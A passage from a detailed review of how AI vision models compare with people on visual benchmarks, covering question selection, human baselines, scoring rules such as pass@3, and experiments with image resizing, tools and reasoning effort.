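Zhang and colleagues found that all six models tended to count too few on their eight counting tasks, and that the models missed a larger share when there was more to count. The rings don't fit this pattern neatly, since some models counted far too many. In both tests, though, errors grow when a picture is crowded, as the binding argument predicts. Errors would also grow if models lost track of what they had already counted, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

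### The comparison with children

BabyVision became known for the claim that models see worse than small children. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of its questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and twelve. Each group had one 45-minute class period.

The paper shows the results as a chart. An article on an AI news site, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, gives approximate values from it:

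| Group or model | Approximate score on the 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Twelve-year-olds | 88% |
| Six-year-olds | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% |
| Three-year-olds | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 12% |

Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, but the three-year-olds got more than half of the questions wrong. That contradicts both the claim in the article's title that they handle these tasks easily and Chen and colleagues' description of them as doing so "effortlessly". The skills involved also keep improving throughout childhood, which doesn't fit well with The Decoder's statement that people develop them in their first months of life.

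Gemini's score differs from the three-year-olds' by about one question out of 20, and from the six-year-olds' by about four. The adult score on all 388 questions is a better baseline for judging whether the gap will last, because it covers every type of puzzle and doesn't depend on how well a three-year-old follows instructions.

### What a scene implies

Humanity's Sixth Sense contains questions that are meant to require more than a closer look at the picture. One photograph shows a wheeled robot lying upside down, and the question is what would have to happen before it could move by itself. The correct answer is that someone would have to turn it over, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels.

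The test has 288 pictures and 234 video clips, half of them longer than 76 seconds. Models and people answered in their own words. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, compared each model's answer with a list of required facts and marked it wrong if any were missing. Guo and colleagues checked the grading by having judges from two other companies regrade five models' answers, and the judges agreed on over 95% of the answers.

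Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest in the comparison, scored 46.6% and 44.6%. People scored 93.1%. They said they were unsure about 63 of the questions but were still right on those 85.7% of the time.

The questions fall into four domains:

| Domain | Example question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | Are the chains between the horses and the plough bearing its weight? | 97.0% | 58.2% | 38.8 |
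| Physical and spatial | Would two more books fit on this shelf? | 94.9% | 53.6% | 41.3 |
| Social | Who will be served next at the ice-cream stand? | 89.1% | 46.1% | 43.0 |
| Abstract and contextual | If the T fell straight down from the shop sign, would it land on the stop sign? | 89.2% | 55.6% | 33.6 |

Astra got all four of these examples wrong. In the bookshelf example, it answered that there was too little space beside the last book. The reference answer is that two more books would fit if someone pushed the leaning ones upright.

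Of the 25 models, 21 scored lowest on social questions. On average, models got 24.4% of these right, compared with 34.1% in the other domains. This may be partly because about three quarters of the social questions use video, compared with 35–40% in the other domains, and nearly all the models did worse on video whatever the subject. People also found the social questions slightly harder than most. Astra, the best model, trailed people by only about two points more on social questions than on physical ones, so any special weakness it has in understanding people is small.

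To check that the questions depend on the visuals, Guo and colleagues gave them to Astra without the pictures and clips. Its score fell to 6.6%. Most of its correct answers looked like lucky guesses, since it got only four of the 522 questions right on all three attempts. When asked whether a rower had passed in front of another boat or behind it, Astra correctly answered "behind" on the first attempt, then changed its answer on the next two.

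Astra was instructed in this run not to guess if it lacked information. A model that always guessed would probably have scored higher, since many of the questions have only two plausible answers. Even so, the drop from 53.6% to 6.6% leaves little doubt that Astra uses the visual input.

The equivalent check in ActiveVision had a different result. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 answered two of the 85 questions correctly with the picture and two without it, so the picture did not measurably help.

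### Seeing, inferring and reasoning

Guo and colleagues also tried to find out why models fail. They had Claude Opus 5 assign one main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, based on the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

| Kind of failure | Share | Main causes, as shares of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: misreading something the scene shows | 53% | Wrong object, person or role (20%); wrong size, distance or fit (12%); wrong facing direction (12%); taking things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space (9%) |
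| Inference: missing or misreading something the scene only implies | 41% | Missed the decisive clue (21%); misread movement or the order of events (8%); misjudged a hidden quantity (7%); misread a feeling or intention (4%) |
| Logic: drawing the wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5% | Lines of sight, changes of viewpoint and consequences (1–3% each) |

The paper also gives a combined figure of 94% for perception and inference, but perception alone accounts for just over half of the failures. Guo and colleagues attribute only 5% to reasoning because they use the word only for logical steps from correct facts. If inference also counts as visual reasoning, reasoning accounts for about 46% of the failures.

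Even with the categories kept apart, the line between them is uncertain. GPT-6 Sol answered that the upside-down robot needed power and a program. It may not have detected that the wheels were in the air, which would be a failure of perception, or it may have detected this but not inferred that it was why the robot couldn't move, which would be a failure of inference. Claude had to choose one cause for every such answer. An early mistake can also hide a later one, because when a model misreads the picture, its answer doesn't show whether it would have reasoned correctly about what was really there.

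The 53% is still surprising, because Guo and colleagues had tried to leave perception out by rejecting questions that an enlarged crop of the picture would answer. But deciding whether a car will fit into a parking space requires seeing how big the space is, and many models got the sizes wrong. On questions about whether one thing fits or works with another, errors of size and fit caused 62% of the failures. On questions about where something is heading, the most common error was misjudging which way it faced.

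Different models also tended to fail in the same way. When five or more models got a question wrong, Claude typically attributed 80% of their errors to the same cause. Part of this agreement comes from the questions. If the only plausible answers are yes and no, all the wrong answers are the same and will probably get the same label. But the agreement suggests that the weaknesses are not limited to one company's models.

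The wrong answers in HumanSightBench show another way perception goes wrong. One picture has a jagged speech bubble containing the non-word "cirto". Astra and three other leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. They apparently gave the word that belongs in such a bubble instead of the letters in it. Another picture hides a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes, and the same models identified it as a cat, a tiger or a fox. Su and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen.

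### A broad survey

A September 2026 survey, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, gives a much more favourable picture. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested Astra and five other models on 34 capabilities, from reading documents to steering a simulated robot. They took material from 55 existing tests and used those tests' human scores where they could.

| Capability | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
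| Mathematics with pictures | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Reading text | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| 3D and multi-view reasoning | 94.1 | 89.6 |
| Visual logic | 87.0 | 81.1 |
| Fine-grained discrimination | 96.5 | 86.1 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| Visual recognition | 98.9 | 77.0 |

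Astra is the only model so far to match people on 2D spatial reasoning. It comes close to them on 3D and is about six points behind on visual logic. The next best model scored 89.1 on 2D spatial reasoning and 67.5 on visual logic.

People are usually ahead even in this survey. Of the 34 capabilities, 16 have a human score, and Astra scores lower on 11. The main difference from the purpose-built tests is that the gap is smaller. Astra is typically about five points behind people across the 16 capabilities, compared with nearly 40 points in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

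For many of the other capabilities, Rasheed and colleagues compared the models with software built for one job. Astra beat a specialised program at finding objects in pictures. It did worse at measuring depth, and its error in reconstructing 3D scenes from several views was about 2.3 times that of the specialised software. When it worked with an image generator to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result had five pins instead of the original four. These tests don't directly compare the models with people, who couldn't draw an accurate depth map by eye either.

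Rasheed and colleagues conclude that models are good at understanding what a picture means and weaker when an answer has to be exact. Many of the failures in the purpose-built tests fit this division, because tracing a rope, matching an outline and counting rings all require exactness. Humanity's Sixth Sense fits less well, because its questions are about meaning and Astra still gets nearly half of them wrong. Some of these errors may occur because the meaning of a scene often depends on exact details, such as whether a chain is slack or taut. But this can't explain the failures in which models missed a feeling or an intention.

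### Why the scores differ so much

Astra shows the clearest contrast. It scored 98.1 for reading text in the survey but 58.0% for reading in HumanSightBench. For counting, it scored 82.7 in the survey and 27.5% in HumanSightBench. Its HumanSightBench scores were lower even though that test allowed three attempts.

Much of the difference comes from how the questions were chosen. After people had checked the questions for HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered well. Suppose a model answers 900 out of 1,000 counting questions correctly, and a test designer then drops 860 of those 900 because they are too easy for models. The model gets 40 of the remaining 140 right, so its score falls from 90% to 29% without any change in the model. People might score close to 100% on both versions. Both of the model's scores are correct, but only the first estimates how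 reliably it counts in general, because the second comes from a set made up mostly of questions it got wrong.

Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed or which models they used for the screening, so readers can't use the 27.5% to calculate a figure for ordinary counting. They also say their scores are not estimates of how common errors are in everyday use.

The right score therefore depends on the claim. A test that collects failures suits the open-class claim, but estimating how often a model will miscount boxes in warehouse photographs requires a sample of such photographs. The survey comes closer to a random sample of everyday vision, but Rasheed and colleagues favoured tests that current models had not yet mastered.

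Such filtering doesn't explain the other low scores. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removed pictures models could solve. Reviewers for Humanity's Sixth Sense accepted or rejected questions based on whether they were clear and required inference. In these tests, the selection happened earlier, when the researchers chose which kinds of task to include. Zhang and colleagues looked for tasks that are hard to describe briefly. Rasheed and colleagues tried to cover all of computer vision, so tracing and exact matching are only a small part of what they measured. Their 55 tests include BabyVision, but one hard test has little effect on an overall result that combines dozens.

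Long tasks can also turn small errors into large gaps. Many questions about spatial relations depend on one or two facts, such as whether the cup is to the left of the plate. Listing ten labels along a rope in order requires getting all ten right. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step would complete such a list only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This can't be the main reason models failed on ropes, since they usually went wrong within a step or two. But it may well matter for better models, whose scores on long tasks could stay low for some time after they become fairly reliable at each step.

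The last difference is how much a model can work out from its knowledge. Chart and mathematics questions come with words, numbers and conventions that narrow down the answer. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on the college-level questions of MMMU without seeing the pictures. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, Astra answered 2.4% of the questions about still images correctly without the pictures. Models look closest to people where knowledge can make up for what they fail to see, although in the "cirto" bubble that knowledge led them to the wrong answer.

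## How questions and human participants are chosen

Su and colleagues used models at the end of their work, to remove questions that had become too easy. Other teams start with questions that models get wrong. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students in a graduate AI course. In October 2025, each student proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers dropped duplicates and any questions that were too hard for people or that models solved easily. Of the 235 questions left, 43 ask for a written answer about a picture.

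For *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026), an annotator drafted a multiple-choice question about a picture, tried it on three or four leading models, and revised it until at least one model got it wrong. The team wrote 2,000 questions this way, about pictures of subjects ranging from crabs to online shopping carts.

### Keeping only the failures

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of 10,000 questions that people find easy, and a test designer keeps only the 500 it missed. The model scores 0% on the new test. A second model that is equally accurate on the original questions, but makes its mistakes independently of the first, scores about 95%. A third model that is also equally accurate, but makes the same mistakes as the first, scores 0%.

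Suppose a model and a group of people each answer 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test keeps only the questions that the model missed, people will score 95% on it and the model will score zero. The test then shows a 95-point gap even though people and the model were equally accurate on the full set. Keeping only the questions that people missed would produce the same gap in the other direction.

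Real models seem to be more like the third model than the second. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, found that most of them made similar mistakes even when trained very differently, while people made different ones. Similarly, in an early round of HumanSightBench testing, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) on all three attempts. If models made their mistakes independently, the published scores of the seven models other than GPT-6 Astra imply that all seven would fail together on only about 1.5% of the questions. All eight failed 62% of the counting questions. So a question that one leading model fails has a good chance of being hard for the others.

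The score of 0 also depends on a model repeating its mistakes. GPT-5 was one of the leading models when the students were looking for failures, yet it later got 37.8% of the 43 picture questions right. The students may have used other models or settings. Chance probably also played a part, since a model that gets a question right half the time can easily fail it on one attempt and pass it on the next.

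Choosing questions because models failed them can exaggerate progress as well as gaps. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score on those 43 questions rose from 37.8% to 58.7%, and Santelmo and colleagues conclude that the newest models are much more robust than those of late 2025. But part of such a rise would occur even if newer models were no better, as long as they made different mistakes from the models the students had tried to defeat. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may be biased toward the weaknesses of two models.

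Yin and colleagues' rule is weaker, because only one model has to fail. Suppose four models each get 80% of the draft questions right and make their mistakes independently. At least one of them fails on 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the drafts, and the designer keeps those. Each model gets 0.8 × (1 − 0.8³) = 39% of the drafts right while at least one other model fails. Its score on the finished test is therefore 39/59, or 66%, compared with 80% on the drafts. The best model on WorldBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64.0%. Its accuracy on the drafts wasn't necessarily 80%, because annotators also rewrote questions to make them harder and the models' errors were surely not independent.

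The rule also makes it harder to rank models. Annotators wrote 1,452 of the questions against GPT-5 and 542 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, because newer models came out during the work. A model that annotators never used has an advantage over both.

A search for questions that models get wrong also collects faulty questions. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 questions in the first example have a wrong answer in the answer key. A model that is right on 95% of the other 9,900 misses 495 of them, and nearly all of its answers to the 100 faulty ones won't match the key. Faulty questions are 1% of the original set but about 17% of the failures (100 out of 595). To catch faulty questions, Yin and colleagues reviewed every question several times, asked volunteers from outside the team to check 100 of them, and used what the volunteers found to guide an AI-assisted review of the rest.

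A collection of questions that a model got wrong can show that the model fails on those questions, and researchers can use it to track whether later models still do. It supports the open-class claim only if people also answer the questions and get them right, and Santelmo and colleagues did not collect human answers. The collection does not provide an estimate of how often a model fails in general. It also cannot show that people see better overall, because nobody has looked equally hard for questions that people get wrong and models get right.

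Guo and colleagues do not report using model failure to select questions for Humanity's Sixth Sense, but they filtered heavily for human agreement. Their annotators wrote 3,466 draft questions, which went through three rounds of human review. The first round left 1,164, the second 559 and the third 522, or 15.1% of the drafts. Reviewers had to approve each question unanimously, which probably raised the human score.

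The choice of questions can also hide a gap between AI and people. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a set of 1,505 visual puzzles. To check whether a test needs its pictures, the researchers replaced each picture with a caption written by one Qwen model and gave the questions to another. The second model's score fell by less than 6.4% on each of three widely used tests, including MMMU, but by 48% on VisReason. A model that sees fine detail poorly could therefore do well on the first three tests if it got the gist of each picture.

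### The human baseline

Filtering questions by human agreement raises human scores. Suppose 99% of adults can answer each of 500 questions, and 70% can answer each of another 500. The average score on all 1,000 is 84.5%. If a designer keeps only the questions that three reviewers all get right, about 485 of the easier questions remain (0.99³ ≈ 0.97), but only about 172 of the harder ones (0.7³ = 0.343). New participants would score about 91% on the remaining questions. The three reviewers would score 100%, so their answers cannot serve as a baseline.

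This is why HumanSightBench has no human score. Su and colleagues required all three adults to be right, with one exception. If one adult had just made a careless mistake, the question could stay after further review.

Twenty annotators answered the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense and scored 93.1%, which suggests that filtering doesn't raise human scores all the way to 100%. However, the paper's figures imply that each question got only one human answer. Annotators were sure of 459 answers and unsure of 63, which adds up to 522, the number of questions. Twenty people are enough for a fairly precise average, but one answer can't show whether a particular question is easy for people.

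The table shows what a study can establish with 3, 10 or 20 participants if each answers every question. The second column is based on an assumed standard deviation of five points in individual scores, so about two thirds of people would score within five points of the average.

| Participants | 95% uncertainty in their average score | If all of them get a question right, the share of adults who can answer it could be as low as |
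|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±12 points | 37% |
| 10 | ±4 points | 74% |
| 20 | ±2 points | 86% |

The last column is based on calculations like this one: if only 37% of adults can answer a question, three random adults will all get it right about 5% of the time (0.37³). By the same standard, a researcher would need 59 people, all answering correctly, to show that at least 95% of adults can answer a question. Showing that a type of task is easy takes far fewer people per question, because researchers can combine answers to many examples.

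ActiveVision's human baseline comes from three people and has an uncertainty of 12 points. That uncertainty makes no difference while the best model is so far behind, but it will matter a great deal if a model reaches 85%.

The choice of participants also matters. Guo and colleagues hired professional annotators through a company, and they warn that agreement within such a narrow group doesn't prove that everyone would draw the same conclusion. The warning applies most to the social questions, where the right answer about someone's intentions depends partly on culture. Graduate students would be a poor choice because they have had years of practice at tests. VisReason takes some of its puzzles from Chinese civil service exams, and people who have prepared for such exams would probably do better on those puzzles than most adults.

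How participants are recruited doesn't always make much difference, though. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs to tell human answers from AI answers. The researchers worried that these people might be careless, so they repeated the tests in their laboratory. The results were similar, except that people in the laboratory judged conversations slightly better. But specialists in AI were better than other people at recognising AI answers, so relevant experience did help.

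Some comparisons use the best participants instead of the average. If twenty people average 85% with a standard deviation of five points, the best of them will typically score about 94%. Combining answers also raises the score. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote will be right 97% of the time. These measures are legitimate, but the claims that some tasks are easy for people concern ordinary adults, so the average is the right baseline for those claims.

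People averaged 71.4% on VisReason, which hardly supports the paper's description of its puzzles as "reliably solvable by humans". On sudoku, people scored 45.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 38.2%. The gap is only seven points partly because most people can't solve these puzzles either. A small gap on a task this hard for people isn't evidence that models have caught up on tasks people find easy.

### Scoring

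Most of the scores for Humanity's Sixth Sense average three separate attempts, which is a way of measuring pass@1 more precisely. HumanSightBench uses pass@3, so one right answer in three is enough. If a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every attempt at every question, then

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on a single attempt (*p* = 0.3) would get at least one of three attempts right on 65.7% of the questions, almost exactly Astra's score of 65.6%. Astra's true single-attempt score may be higher than 30%, because real models get some questions right every time and others never. By contrast, all three people who checked the questions had to be right. Under that rule, a model with *p* = 0.3 would pass on only 2.7% of the questions (0.3³).

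Extra attempts also make it easier to succeed by guessing. One HumanSightBench question asks which of five directions a fox is looking in, and a model that guesses at random three times has a 49% chance of getting it right at least once. On a four-option test like WorldBench, random guessing would give a pass@3 of 58%.

The choice of measure can change which model comes first. On the picture questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% over four attempts and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 64.5%, but Flash got more questions right at least once, 83.7% to 76.7%. With only 43 questions, neither difference is reliable. Pass@3 or pass@4 is useful when someone can check the answers and pick the right one, but a comparison with people who answered once should use pass@1.

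The answer format matters too. For multiple-choice and fill-in questions, VisReason requires the model's final answer to match the reference exactly. Some other questions require the model to give the coordinates of a box around something. The answer counts only if the overlap between the model's box and the correct one is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the correct box is 20 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 7 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 13 × 20 = 260 square pixels and the total area is 540. The ratio is 0.48, so the answer is wrong, although the model may well have found the right thing.

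On VisReason's spot-the-difference puzzles, models averaged 1.3% and people 77.4%. Misplaced boxes may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.2% on another group of box questions with the same 50% threshold and only 4.8% on spot-the-difference. The researchers chose that threshold partly because it gave what they considered a more reasonable spread of model scores. It would have been safer to set it before looking at the scores.

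When models answer in their own words, another AI model usually grades the answers. Santelmo and colleagues compared their AI judge with human graders on more than 100 answers. The two agreed on 96.6% of the text answers and 90.9% of the generated images. Guo and colleagues compared AI judges with each other and found that they ranked the models in the same order, although one was stricter by 2.4 points on average. This agreement is reassuring, but AI judges could share a mistake that a person would catch. Su and colleagues report no manual check of their judge's decisions.

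Judges' mistakes usually make a large gap look slightly smaller. If a judge misgrades 3.4% of correct answers and 3.4% of wrong ones, a model with a true score of 10% gets about 12.7%, because the judge accepts a few of its many wrong answers. People with a true score of 98% get about 94.7%. The gap shrinks from 88 points to 82, so errors of this size cannot have created the large gaps in these tests.

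Chance is another source of uncertainty, especially in small tests. GPT-5.5 got 9 of the 85 ActiveVision questions right, or 10.6%. The 95% range is about 6% to 19%, if the 85 questions are a random sample of those the test's generators could produce. The range would be wider for other kinds of task, because all nine right answers came from six of the 17 kinds. Guo and colleagues give an uncertainty of about four percentage points either way for Astra's score of 53.6% on the 522 questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense.

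### Passing for human

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, measures whether AI answers can pass for human ones. The gap in its title is therefore different from the large gaps in the tests above. The paper is the final version of a study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ActiveVision. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. Human and AI judges then tried to tell which answers came from people, in a total of 72,191 tests.

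In the vision tasks, people and AI systems named the main colour of a picture, listed three things they saw in it, or looked around it while the researchers recorded where they looked (the AI systems produced simulated eye movements). A judge usually saw one answer at a time and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. The researchers combined the results into a single measure:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of AI answers judged AI)

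A value of 0.5 means that judges cannot tell the two apart, and 1 means that they always can.

| Vision task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Listing three things | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

These values are close to 0.5 partly because the judges had little information. A list of three words contains few clues about its author, and people have no experience of judging eye movements. As a check, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and the judges were right only half the time. Simple classifiers did better than the human judges on most tasks, although in most of the tests the classifiers had training and the people did not. The human and AI answers therefore differed in ways that the human judges missed.

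How human an answer seems is separate from whether it is correct. Some tasks, such as listing three things in a picture, have no single correct answer. In a captioning task, the GIT model scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for human ones. If asked to count HumanSightBench's 106 coloured rings, a model that answered "106" within a second would be accurate but obviously a machine, while one that answered "about a hundred" after a minute would seem human but be wrong. The study's results are therefore compatible with a large gap in accuracy, and they aren't evidence for or against any of the three claims about whether the gap will last.

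### A fair test of each claim

The fixed-task claim could be tested with the prediction that no model will match people at tracing tangled ropes by the end of 2028. The two sides would first agree on a picture generator, the range of rope lengths and crossings, and the tools a model may use. The generator would then produce 500 new pictures. Twenty ordinary adults would answer 25 each, and the model would answer all 500, all with one attempt per picture. Nobody would remove a picture because people or the model found it hard.

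If the AI and the adults both scored about 95%, the uncertainty in the difference would be roughly three points, or somewhat more if some adults were much better than others. With 85 pictures, it would be nearly seven points. How close counts as a match should also be decided beforehand, for example a difference clearly smaller than five points.

A fair test of the open-class claim has to separate searching for failures from measuring them. Searchers could try any kind of visual task and keep the kinds that the models fail. A second team would then make several hundred new examples of each kind and give them to new participants and to the models, including some models the searchers had never used. Without this second stage, some of the findings would be due to luck. If searchers try 200 kinds of task with five examples each, a model that is right half the time on every kind will fail all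 five examples on about six kinds by chance.

The searchers should also record how many kinds of task they tried. If one in ten holds up this year and one in a thousand does in three years, the open-class claim will still be true but much less important. A university course like the one behind Blind-Spots-Bench could repeat the exercise every autumn, with the same instructions and amount of time, and count how many questions pass the second stage.

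A test of the lag claim can use a generator that produces each maze both as a picture and as a list of which squares connect. Unlike a caption, which leaves things out, the list contains everything the model needs. Choosing mazes because models fail them as pictures would build the lag into the test, so the designer must avoid doing that.

Suppose a model solves 120 of 1,000 mazes only when they are given as text and 40 only when they are given as pictures. Its lag on mazes is (120 − 40) / 1,000, or eight percentage points. Researchers would repeat the measurement on other kinds of problem and on later models. Once models solve nearly all the problems in both forms, researchers would have to make the problems harder and test the older models on them again.

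## Experiments that change one condition

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. To find out, researchers can keep the model and the questions the same and change one condition, such as the size of the picture, the amount of reasoning or the tools. If the score rises sharply, the model already had much of the ability it needed, but the old conditions kept its score low.

### How the picture reaches the model

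In *ResVision*, the AllSpark Team raised the average score of four models on BabyVision, the test based on children's puzzles, from 44% to 72% without retraining them. Most of the gain came from resizing the pictures, even though enlarging a picture adds no information to it. The models were Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Enlargement helps because the encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors, loses fine detail. The team showed this in the Qwen model using narrow stripes, with four light-dark pairs across each 32-pixel-wide image token. On a scale from 0 (the same) to 2 (opposite), swapping the light and dark stripes made a difference of 1.63 at the encoder's first step but only 0.05 in its final output. The encoder had therefore lost most of the difference, leaving the language model very little to tell the two patterns apart. Enlarging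 the picture puts fewer stripes in each token, so more of the pattern survives.

The method has two parts. The first chooses a size for each picture. Software divides the picture into token-sized squares, keeps the quarter of them with the strongest edges, and measures how finely the brightness varies there. It then scales the picture by

s = p × f / 0.77

Here p is the width of a token in pixels, and f is the frequency, in repeats per pixel, below which 90% of the variation lies. The team chose 0.77 because its tests showed that the Qwen encoder preserves detail up to about 0.77 repeats per token. Suppose a diagram of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels. Then f is 0.05, p × f is 1.6 repeats per token, and s is about 2.1. The diagram grows to roughly 2,080 pixels on each side and uses about 4,200 tokens instead of 980. The method allows between 512 and 4,608 tokens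 per picture, so a very fine texture is enlarged less than the formula specifies.

The second part lets the model request enlarged crops. Each crop comes with the complete picture, because models often lose track of where an isolated crop came from. For example, the model had to decide whether a volleyball player in a photograph was about to bump the ball or set it. Her whole posture showed a bump, but a crop of her arms and the ball suggested a set. The model answered correctly in all three runs without crops, incorrectly in all three with isolated crops, and correctly again when the whole picture came with the crop.

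The gains on BabyVision differ greatly by type of puzzle. These are averages over the four models:

| Type of puzzle | Questions | Original picture | Isolated crops | Resizing, and crops with the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 163 | 42.3% | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| Pattern recognition | 51 | 64.1% | 72.1% | 90.4% |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7% | 49.9% | 68.1% |
| Visual tracking | 83 | 40.0% | 41.9% | 50.7% |

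Resizing alone, without any crops, brought the overall average to 63%. That is 19 of the 27 points gained.

The models in *ResVision* still reasoned in words, yet more than half of their errors on the fine-discrimination puzzles disappeared. So on many of these puzzles, models had lost the detail before they wrote anything, rather than when they put exact shapes into words, which is how Chen and colleagues explained some of the earlier failures.

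Visual tracking, which includes mazes and tangled lines, improved much less. A clearer picture helps a model see each stretch of a line, but the model still has to join the stretches in the right order.

Choosing the right size for each picture works better than giving every picture more tokens. On a group of five tests, Kimi-K3 averaged 78.7% when every picture got about 2,048 tokens and 73.6% when every picture got 5,120. It averaged 82.0% with a size chosen for each picture.

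BabyVision is also an unusually favourable case. Across 29 tests, the complete method raised the four models' average by only 3.9 points, from 72.1% to 75.9%. On CountQA, a counting test, their average rose from 67.3% to 68.9%. The team also used BabyVision pictures for some of its diagnosis, so a new set of puzzles would be a stricter test.

A different harness did better on tracking. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol one tool that enlarges any rectangle of the picture and another that returns the exact colours of chosen pixels as numbers. On 39 BabyVision questions, 20 with mazes and 19 with connecting lines, the model's score rose from 41.0% to 63.2%, averaged over three runs. Adults score 92.3% on these two types of question.

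The "isolated crops" column above comes from the AllSpark Team's own run of the same harness, in which tracking hardly improved. That run used other models, covered all 83 tracking questions and allowed at most four tool calls. Four calls are few for a long maze, so the limit may explain part of the difference. Han and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling the model to say what each enlarged view should settle and then check whether it did. Their result therefore reflects the combined effect of the tools and the instructions. The 22-point gain is also only a rough estimate, because they tested few questions.

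How models receive the input matters for video as well. Guo and colleagues varied the maximum number of frames that models received from each clip in Humanity's Sixth Sense, their test of what scenes imply. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points when the limit rose from 10 frames to 500. Some of its failures with 10 frames probably occurred because the frames left out the decisive moment, rather than because the model misunderstood what it saw.

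### The same problem as text and as a picture

To test the lag claim, that vision will keep trailing text and code, researchers need to compare results on the same problem when only its form changes. Han and colleagues did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules the player must discover. Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, so software can present it as a picture or as rows of numbers.

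With the complete harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with and without pictures. It scored 99.0 with pictures, where 100 means needing no more moves than first-time human players. It also made fewer moves with pictures and used 31 million tokens per game, compared with 72 million without them.

With a simple harness, the model seemed to do much better with pictures than with text grids. The organisers had reported a score of 13.3 with text, and Han and colleagues got 47.3 with pictures. They suspect that much of the gain came from pictures taking up less of the model's limited context, since a text grid uses about 4,000 tokens and a picture about 308. The two scores also come from different ways of accessing the model, which makes the comparison less exact.

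The model showed no lag on flat, clean graphics. This result doesn't refute the lag claim, because the scores were too close to 100 to reveal a difference. The games were also public before the model's release and may have been in its training data.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the games' appearance, drawing them in three dimensions. The score fell from 99.0 to 84.1, and the number of moves rose from 9,126 to 20,640. Because the rules were the same, the extra moves came from the new appearance. This result is more informative about vision than the comparison with text, and it suggests that depth is a particular problem.

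### More reasoning

Letting models reason for longer barely helped on ActiveVision, the test with the tangled ropes, which suggests that they don't fail mainly because they answer too quickly. Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting, which made each question nearly a hundred times as expensive. Its score rose from two correct answers out of 85 (2.4%) to nine (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at a setting that cost 31 times as much as its cheapest one.

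On two tasks that ask for differences between panels, more reasoning mostly made GPT-5.5 report fewer differences but did not make it better at comparing the panels. Without reasoning, it missed 73% of the real differences and wrongly flagged 21% of the identical places. At medium effort and above, it flagged nothing, so it missed every real difference.

Results on Humanity's Sixth Sense are less consistent. Guo and colleagues report scores for each of the test's 11 subdomains, and the totals given here are approximations based on those scores. GPT-6 Astra scored about 40% at medium effort, 46% and 48% at the next two settings, and 50% at the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 gained only about two points between medium and its highest tested setting, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained almost nothing.

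Scores in some subdomains fell as effort rose. Astra's score on retrodiction, which means working out what happened before the picture, fell by 14 points between the second and third effort settings. Guo and colleagues take such drops as a sign that deliberate reasoning isn't the main source of success on their test. But this drop amounts to seven questions out of 50, with one attempt at each, and it followed a 16-point rise. If every answer were an independent draw, a swing at least that large would happen by chance about one time in six. Repeated answers to the same question vary less than independent draws would, but the study contains 66 comparisons of this kind, so a few large swings are unsurprising. Astra's steady overall rise is better evidence, and it shows that reasoning helps this model.

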